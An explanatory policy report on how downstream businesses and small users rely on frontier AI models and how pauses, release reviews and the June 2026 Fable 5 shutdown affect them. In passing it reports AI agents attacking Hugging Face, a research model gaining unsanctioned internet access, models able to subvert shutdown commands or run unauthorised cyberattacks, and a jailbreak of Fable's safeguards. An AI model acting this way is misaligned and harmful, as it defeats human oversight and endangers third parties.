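# Representation of downstream businesses and small users in frontier AI governance

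## Who builds on frontier AI models without making them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one. The leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and most other users pay for access to these models. Some are software companies that build products around a model and sell them under their own names. Many more people and firms buy those products or use ChatGPT directly. Governments and the developers do most of the negotiating over proposals to pause, slow or restrict frontier AI, but the outcome would also change what these customers can buy and how much they pay.

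### One request, there and back

To check a commercial lease for anything unusual, a lawyer in a two-person practice might upload it to a contract-review product made by a ten-person software company that has never trained a model. The company's code extracts the text, adds instructions (the prompt) and perhaps some standard clauses for comparison, and sends everything to a frontier developer. The request travels through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The developer's servers check the software company's account and usage limits, run the text through the model specified in the request, and send back an answer. The software company's code then checks and formats the answer and shows it to the lawyer.

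Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe the same arrangement in a Brookings Institution commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They attribute it to the cost of building a model, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars.

A single request costs very little. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Suppose the lease and the instructions come to 20,000 tokens and the answer to 1,500. At the prices listed in *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra, the request costs 11 cents on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model ($4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens) and about 28 cents on the more expensive Fable 5.1. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, might make thirty such requests, which would cost $3.30 on Opus.

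The software company decides how to word the prompt, which documents to include, what checks an answer must pass, what the lawyer pays, and which available model to call, but not what the model costs. Prices have fallen lately. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Anthropic is strict about discounts once a business has used up the tokens it bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

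The developer also decides when to replace or retire a version of the model, and how fast to serve each customer. It writes the terms of use and can close the account of anyone who breaks them. This power is significant, since Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The developer can also stop supplying a company altogether, as Anthropic did with the coding company Windsurf in mid-2025.

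Model developers also sell their own applications, sometimes in the same market as their customers. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists access to models as one of four chokepoints in the AI supply chain, alongside computing power, data and distribution. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to ban developers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service.

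### Three kinds of customer

The software company in this example is a downstream business, meaning its product or operations run on a model that another company made. Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to law firms, are real examples. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names both as API customers that will be able to build on its version of GPT-6 Astra for legal work. A downstream business has an account with the developer or with a cloud company that resells access. It receives the developer's notices and employs people who could switch it to a different model.

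The law practice has none of this. It develops no AI product, its only contract is with the software company, and it may not know whose model processes its leases. If the developer withdraws the model, the practice finds out when the product gets worse, costs more or stops working.

Individuals are the largest group by headcount, and they mostly deal with the developer directly, through a free account or a subscription on standard terms. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app at more than a billion monthly users. The term "small user" covers individuals as well as small organisations that use AI tools for their own work but build no AI product. The two groups overlap. More than 60% of AI users in the United States say they use the tools for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and a freelance translator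 on a $20 monthly plan is both a consumer and a business.

US law has no single size limit for small businesses. Under the Small Business Act, a small business must be independently owned and operated and must not dominate its field. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, sets a ceiling for each industry, in employees or in average annual receipts. Under its 2023 table, a software publisher could have up to $47 million in receipts and still count as small, and some manufacturers could have 1,500 employees.

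The European Union uses one definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise across industries, from a 2003 Commission recommendation. Such an enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Within that group, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, and a microenterprise has fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million.

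A downstream business need not be small by either test. The coding tool Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before its maker hired any salespeople for large clients, according to the annual market report of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). That is four times the American revenue ceiling for a small software publisher, yet the company still depended on other companies' models.

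### How much money, and how few suppliers

As a measure of how much businesses depend on AI models, Ramzanali and Wheeler report in their Brookings piece that payments for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025, citing Menlo. But Tully and colleagues, the source of that figure, used it for everything companies spent on generative AI that year. That total included $19 billion for applications and $12.5 billion for model APIs, with the rest going to training and other infrastructure. Spending on model access was therefore about a third of what Ramzanali and Wheeler report.

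Growth was still steep. Menlo Ventures (2025) had earlier estimated that API spending alone rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, ending in mid-2025.

The $12.5 billion figure is a rough estimate. Tully and colleagues combined their own market model with a survey of 495 American decision-makers at companies already using AI, and they left out model serving by cloud companies such as Amazon. We can learn little about ten-person firms from such a sample. Menlo also invests in Anthropic.

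Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts company spending on AI deployment far higher, at $177 billion. The two Menlo reports do not form one series, because the new figure is an annualised rate as of September 2026 and Menlo now gives $33 billion for 2025 instead of its earlier $37 billion.

Anthropic receives 55% of company spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news account of the Menlo report. Their combined share is 95%, up from the 88% that Tully and colleagues estimated for the same three companies a year earlier.

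a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* ranks the three differently, with OpenAI first at about 56% of spending. It comes from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and is based on a survey of 100 chief information officers at very large companies. Those officers expected OpenAI to hold 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, a combined 89%, according to Emarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. So each venture firm finds its own investment in the lead, but both find that the three companies take around nine dollars in ten, and that agreement is better evidence than either ranking. The totals warrant some scepticism, because Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found three widely cited figures for 2025 that differ by a factor of 40 and judged none of them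 wrong.

The other Brookings figure concerns Y Combinator, a programme that funds startups in batches. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 batch were "AI-native", meaning built around AI from the start, and that nearly all depended on the three big developers. The most likely source of the nine in ten figure is a count by the data vendor Extruct AI. Its *Y Combinator S25 Batch Analysis*, written by Chepenko, classed 141 of 160 companies (88%) as AI-native. Most had ten employees or fewer. The research firm CB Insights put the AI-native share of the fall 2025 batch at 92%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Infrastructure Trends and Y Combinator backed Startups Examined in New Report* (2026).

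Neither count is evidence for or against the claim about the three developers. Chepenko's dataset covers industry, headcount, funding and much else, but not which developer's model a company uses. The claim is plausible given the market shares, but it is still an inference.

According to Sacra, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers brought in at least $100,000 each over the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of the company's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. That averages roughly $2.2 million a year for each large account and $230 for each small one. Most of the 40 million are presumably individuals, since Anthropic (2025) counted only some 300,000 business customers a year earlier. The five largest accounts alone brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer would notice the loss of one of those five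 accounts, but not the loss of the ten-person software company, let alone the law practice.

### Changing models

The first step in switching models is easy for a downstream business. Most frontier models take in and produce text, and many suppliers accept requests in nearly the same format, so the business may only need to change the address, account key and model name. Routing services such as OpenRouter remove the need for even these changes. The business writes its code once, and the service forwards each request to whichever model the business picks.

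Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, though Anthropic has been steering enterprise customers into multi-year deals that offer discounts in return for minimum spending.

Companies do use multiple AI providers and switch between them. In *Contested Ground* (2025), Asoni, Farronato and colleagues surveyed business leaders and found firms working with several providers at once, probably because they feared lock-in. (Three of the four researchers have advised technology firms on AI antitrust matters, and Farronato has since joined an Anthropic advisory council.) PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (August 2026) described customers moving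 to lower-cost alternatives to Anthropic's top model. Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

But the product may not work properly even if the request goes through. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, points out that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, already let users choose among rival models, but that replacing models wholesale carries migration costs. Retesting is probably the largest. The contract-review company has worded its prompts to suit one model, and a different model will respond to them differently. Before lawyers can rely on the replacement, somebody competent has to run old leases through it and read the output.

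The difficulty of switching models depends on what the company has built. Tully and colleagues found in late 2025 that only 16% of deployments at large companies, and 27% at startups, were true agents. Most of the rest ran a fixed sequence around a single model call, which is comparatively easy to move to another model. With agents, small differences between models compound over many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and its replacement 97%, and errors are independent, the chance of completing thirty steps without an error drops from 74% to 40%. Agents have since spread quickly, and 岳 reports that they now account for 80% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, but switching is probably harder now than the 2025 surveys suggest.

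A company that builds on a model also has obligations to its own clients. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a software company that handles personal data on a client's behalf needs the client's authorisation before it passes that data to a new subcontractor. If the authorisation is general, the company must still tell clients about the change and give them a chance to object. US health privacy rules require a written agreement with each subcontractor that handles patient data. A model's data terms can also rule it out for some buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data-retention issues with the Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

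Much of this work takes about the same effort whether a company has fifty clients or five thousand, so it is a bigger burden for the smaller company. The law practice can only change products, not models. An individual can open an account elsewhere in minutes but has to leave saved projects and habits behind.

The evidence of easy switching also comes from customers who moved when it suited them, while the alternatives stayed on sale. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo survey in which companies' top reasons for changing models were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). An account with each of the three developers protects a company against a decision by one of them, but not against a rule that binds all three. Such a rule would leave the company with whatever models it still allowed and, to a disputed extent, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone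 can download and run.

How would a restriction affect the software company, the law practice and the individual subscriber? And how could they make themselves heard before governments or developers adopt it?

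## What would a pause or restriction stop, and what would keep running?

The contract-review company sends its leases to a model that a developer has already trained, tested and put on sale. Most restrictions now under discussion would leave that model running, because they apply to models that do not exist yet or that only the developer's staff can use. A few could shut it down, and readers can't reliably tell which ones from the names of the proposals.

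"Pacing" is an especially loose term, and IFP, a Washington think tank, complains that it could cover many different policies. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the request and notes that it would prepare for later coordination without changing the pace now. The letter would therefore change nothing for an API customer until somebody built and used the tools.

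Those policies are easier to compare by asking what they act on. A developer trains a model, uses it internally (partly for research on the next one), releases it to customers and keeps it in service until it retires it. A rule can apply at any of these points, and an API customer would probably notice the following:

| What the rule acts on | First day | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
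| Training new models | No change | One or two missed upgrades | Much the same model, unless foreign developers have overtaken it |
| Releasing new models | No change, or a postponed launch | Upgrades a month late under a 30-day review; possibly none under an open-ended block | Still a month late, or far behind what the developer uses itself |
| Using a model to build the next one | No change | Little or nothing | Upgrades some months later than otherwise |
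| Models already in service | Requests fail | A replacement model, after retesting | A permanent move, a restored model or a discontinued product |

### Halting or slowing training

Training a model and serving it to customers are separate jobs, so a developer can stop one and continue the other. OpenAI has twice paused some of its training while continuing to serve customers. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

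Both pauses covered work inside the company, and there is no sign that customers lost access to anything. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It might have done so a little earlier without the pauses, but it had not announced a release date to customers.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety work was not ready. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay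 is substantial for Anthropic's position against OpenAI, but the contract-review company would hardly notice it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop training for much longer. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no end date and also requires the department to be running and to have a process for reviewing models before the pause ends. Before the department could write rules, Congress would have to fund it as a cabinet department, and it would have to hire people who understand frontier models. A two-year pause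 seems at least as likely as a six-month one.

In an ordinary training halt, customers might still get new models for a while, because developers could release what they had already trained. The bill would block those releases too, because developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

After two years the contract-review company would have a model about as capable as the one it started with. Fewer new versions would mean fewer retirements, so the company would spend less time rewording prompts and retesting old leases. But the sponsors' summary does not specify whether "development" includes correcting a model already on sale. If it does, a security flaw found in the first month could still be there at the end of the two years.

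A halt in the United States alone would also change which model is the best available. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If Chinese developers kept going, their models would probably be ahead well before the two years were up, and American businesses would have to find out whether their clients and the law would let them switch to those models.

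Amodei opposes a general pause but wants conditional ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, covering risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators, a limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, as Parekh describes it, a developer whose model crossed a capability threshold could not train or deploy it without matching progress in safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting computing power for research, because it gives developers a reason to build safer technology. A federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted. The pause might bind one developer but not another, and a business with accounts at several could then still buy upgrades.

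A limit on research computing would affect customers differently. California's SB 27, a bill introduced on December 8, 2026, would cap the share of a very large developer's computing that goes into frontier research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The developer would have to find another use for the rest, most obviously serving customers. Customers might therefore get faster responses or higher usage limits at first, but over time the developer might buy fewer chips.

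### Holding back a release

The main US government check on AI model releases is officially voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but the order disclaims any licensing requirement. As the title suggests, Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought the order too weak and wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

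Delays from fixed-length reviews don't accumulate if the developer keeps working on the next model during each review. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and the government takes 30 days to review each one. Customers still get a new model every four months, but each arrives a month late. After two years they are one month behind, rather than six.

An open-ended gate has no such limit. Anthropic has imposed such a gate on itself by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that screens requests for dangerous uses. Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. The release pause has no announced length. Johnson's article says it will last six weeks, but that is the length of the delay in pretraining. The pause will end when Anthropic decides that its classifiers are good enough, which makes it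 hard for downstream businesses to plan products around the next model. Meanwhile, they can keep using the models already on sale.

A restriction may not affect all customers equally. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general launch and give customers different levels of access after officials raised concerns about the model's capabilities. In a tiered release, some customers start building with a model while others wait, and a ten-person company has little chance of being among the first to get access.

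If a restriction covers only release to outsiders, the developer's own staff can still use a model that customers cannot buy, including to build applications that compete with those customers' products. A longer restriction would increase that advantage. Amodei's proposed law would reduce it by requiring developers to assess risks when they begin internal use as well as before release. Government or licensed testers could also block internal training. Anthropic says it has already limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

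### Making the developer wait before using a model for research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was an incident in July in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The other was that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei warned that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

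The November essay proposes a law that would make developers wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and may lengthen it. During the wait, it will still use new models for safety and security work.

The wait does not prevent sales. A similar rule in SB 27 would explicitly let a developer serve the new model to customers during the waiting period, but not use it internally to automate frontier research. This is nearly the reverse of a release gate. For a couple of months, the contract-review company could use the new model on its leases while the developer's own researchers kept using the old one.

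Each 90-day wait would leave customers less than 90 days behind. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor. During the wait they keep using the predecessor and do work that would have taken 75 days with the new model, so they end up 15 days behind. If developers produce six such models in two years, customers end up about three months behind. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day version would put them two weeks behind.

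The delay depends on how much each model speeds up research. If every new model doubled the pace, a 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days each time and by about nine months over the two years. Doubling is probably too high an estimate for a single model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times, but that speed-up came from several generations of models combined. The delay would also be shorter if developers were limited more by chips than by research effort.

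### Taking away a model that customers already use

Only a restriction on models already in use would break the contract-review product on the first day. One such restriction came in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Amodei's essay from the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government reverse a release as well as block one.

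The Sanders-Casar bill might do it on a much larger scale, depending on how an agency or court read the definition of superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, nobody may "develop or deploy" a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

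Read literally, the first part could cover models now on sale. The best of them already outperform most people at programming, mathematics and much professional writing. The summary does not specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert, or how many domains make a broad range. Cappelletti's report describes the threshold as exceeding human ability, while the summary says "match or exceed". A fair number of existing products may meet the summary's wording but not Cappelletti's.

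The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November 2026 Reason article whose headline says the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". The sponsors' summary does not list the traits, but it does mention two capabilities that the new agency would ensure are removed from frontier systems: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Developers have found versions of both in recent models. Removing them would not necessarily mean withdrawing the models, but customers would have to repeat their tests on the modified versions.

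The bill should arguably be read more narrowly, because it sets up a review process for approving advanced systems, and that process would have little use if everything near the current frontier were banned outright. The sponsors probably do not intend to shut down contract-review software, but the summary does not rule that out. A cautious supplier would act early, because companies that broke the rules would face forced dissolution (the "corporate death penalty") and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

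Those penalties apply to any person or entity, not just frontier developers. "Deploy" is ambiguous, and a software company that connects a banned model to its product and sells the result has arguably deployed it. Amodei's proposed law, by contrast, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would affect the contract-review company only indirectly, through costs that arise because the law binds its supplier.

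Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes, though President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Reason reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. If the drafters followed the SB 27 model, the narrower ban would restrict what developers do with their models internally but not customers' access.

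### What the texts say about customers

None of these proposals has much to say about the people who use the models, although some come closer than others.

In a passage of their letter that Reece (2026) quotes, the employees argue that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time". Those groups include downstream businesses and law practices, but the employees direct their request for an international effort to the US government. They do not ask that users be consulted about when to use the option.

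Amodei writes in his September essay that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This is the closest any of these texts comes to consultation. But the three steps in the essay's plan assign work to developers, outside evaluators and governments, and none gives the public, or customers in particular, a way to have that say.

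In the November essay, Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, rival companies become interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. The five accounts that supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue have some of this influence, but the law practice has very little. The essay's five principles deal with risks inside the developers and do not include notice to customers or a transition period between the announcement of a restriction and its full effect.

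Amodei also writes in the essay that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with the new law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That could help a customer injured by an unsafe model, but probably not one who lost business because a regulator blocked a model.

The sponsors' summary of the Sanders-Casar bill does not mention customers, existing products, small firms or transition arrangements. The bill would create an advisory board of experts to give "independent scientific and technical advice". The omission matters more here than in Amodei's essays, because this proposal is the most likely to affect a model that people already depend on. Customers would need a transition if deployment were banned, but not if a developer had to wait before starting internal research.

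The June executive order sets up a framework between the government and the developers. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A downstream business therefore cannot find out what requirements a model has to meet or how long a review usually takes, and it would need to know both to object usefully.

### Too self-serving, or too slow?

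According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, although Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the September call within hours.

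In his September essay, Amodei had already acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, and replied that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". The plan's design is better evidence than this stated motive that Anthropic is not trying to burden small competitors with paperwork. The plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, lets states pass stricter laws and does not shield developers from lawsuits.

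But customers have a different reason to worry about capture. According to the September essay, coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition for that advantage benefits customers and is part of why prices have fallen. If a rule slows all three leaders equally, none has to fear that a rival will launch something better next month. Chatbot subscribers have already sued several developers for publicly supporting a slowdown.

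Supporters of a full pause think the plan does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and says that Amodei proposes to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that developers would need six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks at most.

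Anthropic responds that the 14-day period may grow, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. Amodei calls pausing in general "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build advanced AI, that the benefits of AI are large, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

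*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) addresses the point about authoritarian states. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is a better reply to the claim that a pause is undesirable than to the claim that it is infeasible, because the plan depends on a deal that neither government has offered.

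For the contract-review company, Amodei's and Lifland's plans would at first differ less than the argument suggests. Lifland's pause applies to research and development, and Lifland and colleagues also support SB 27, which lets developers keep serving customers. Under either plan, the company could probably keep checking leases with its current model. The plans would differ later in whether the company gets a better model in a few months or waits for years.

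## What happened to customers when access to a model was cut or limited?

The export controls of June 2026 are the best-documented case of a government taking away a frontier model that customers were already paying for. Developers have also released some models only to selected organisations, and Anthropic once cut off a customer for its own commercial reasons.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

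Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud, told the Trump administration that Amazon researchers had jailbroken the new model by finding prompts that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

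Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, they called at 1pm Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm, and users lost Fable at about 10pm. (*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, attributes the 90-minute deadline to the letter, but the company source places it in the earlier call.) Customers had a few hours' warning at most, and only if they read Anthropic's announcement that evening.

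On June 26 the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls altogether on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1 for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. Customers using Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Why an order about nationality shut out everyone

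The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under export law, foreign nationals include anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated outside the United States. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the restriction also covered people such as a French engineer working in Boston on a visa.

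Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking is even harder for models sold through an API. When the contract-review company sends a lease, Anthropic can identify the company's account but not the lawyer who uploaded the document or that lawyer's citizenship.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely, and in a narrow sense it did. It could perhaps have kept serving organisations able to vouch for every user, such as defence contractors that already keep citizenship records. The law firm Steptoe points out in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that the alternative was to obtain licences covering all the foreign nationals affected. Neither was practical on a Friday evening under threat of prosecution. Vouching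 for users would also have favoured employers with compliance departments over ten-person companies.

The government could have restricted access more precisely. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights (its trained parameters), controlling its dangerous outputs and controlling all use of it. A rule about weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The June 26 letter was narrower in a different way. It approved named organisations together with their foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), so those organisations did not have to sort their employees by nationality. *The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the government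 singled out foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public comment. The letter was probably the wrong tool for this case. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China. It also cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Customers who send prompts to a model receive answers but don't see its weights or code.

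The government would probably point to distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered remote access.

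### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, later said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Albergotti also reports suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this during the dispute.

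Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of these flaws. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried could do the same, including its own Haiku 4.5.

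The company also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be set by statute, transparent, and based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

The two sides disagree on whether the government had approved the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew of the plan and did not object.

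The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had supplied the copy. The government has a better case on how Anthropic behaved. By the end of June the company had trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so a fix was possible. If Anthropic had offered on Friday morning to pause Fable while it built one, customers would still have lost the model for a while, but the company might have been able to give them some warning.

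### What customers had to do

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for Fable. Some customers barely noticed the change. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a software company's own account, describes a system that automatically sent Fable requests to Opus, at a lower price and with no work for the company's clients. When Fable returned, Cosmic turned it back on in seconds. The developer who wrote *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, also moved to Opus and reports that no project stalled. (The post mentions six days of work with a model that had been on sale for three, so its details may not be reliable.)

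Falling back to an older model is less useful when it cannot run what the newer model built. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a project by Gene Kim, co-author of *Vibe Coding*, that depended on tools Fable had written. Kim discovered the problem before the shutdown, when Fable refused a task and the session switched to Opus, which could not operate the tools.

The most serious complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. On June 23 Legion sued the federal government, asking a court in Washington to set the directive aside and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable and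 that the model was integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It wrote in the complaint that every day without the model "sidelines its engineers", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*.

These claims seem overstated. Fable had been available for only three days before the shutdown, and Legion's Canadian developers could still use Opus 4.8. Legion argues more convincingly that a company cannot regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. But its competitors lost Fable too, so Legion could fall behind only those that were using another developer's model more effectively. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it had asked for.

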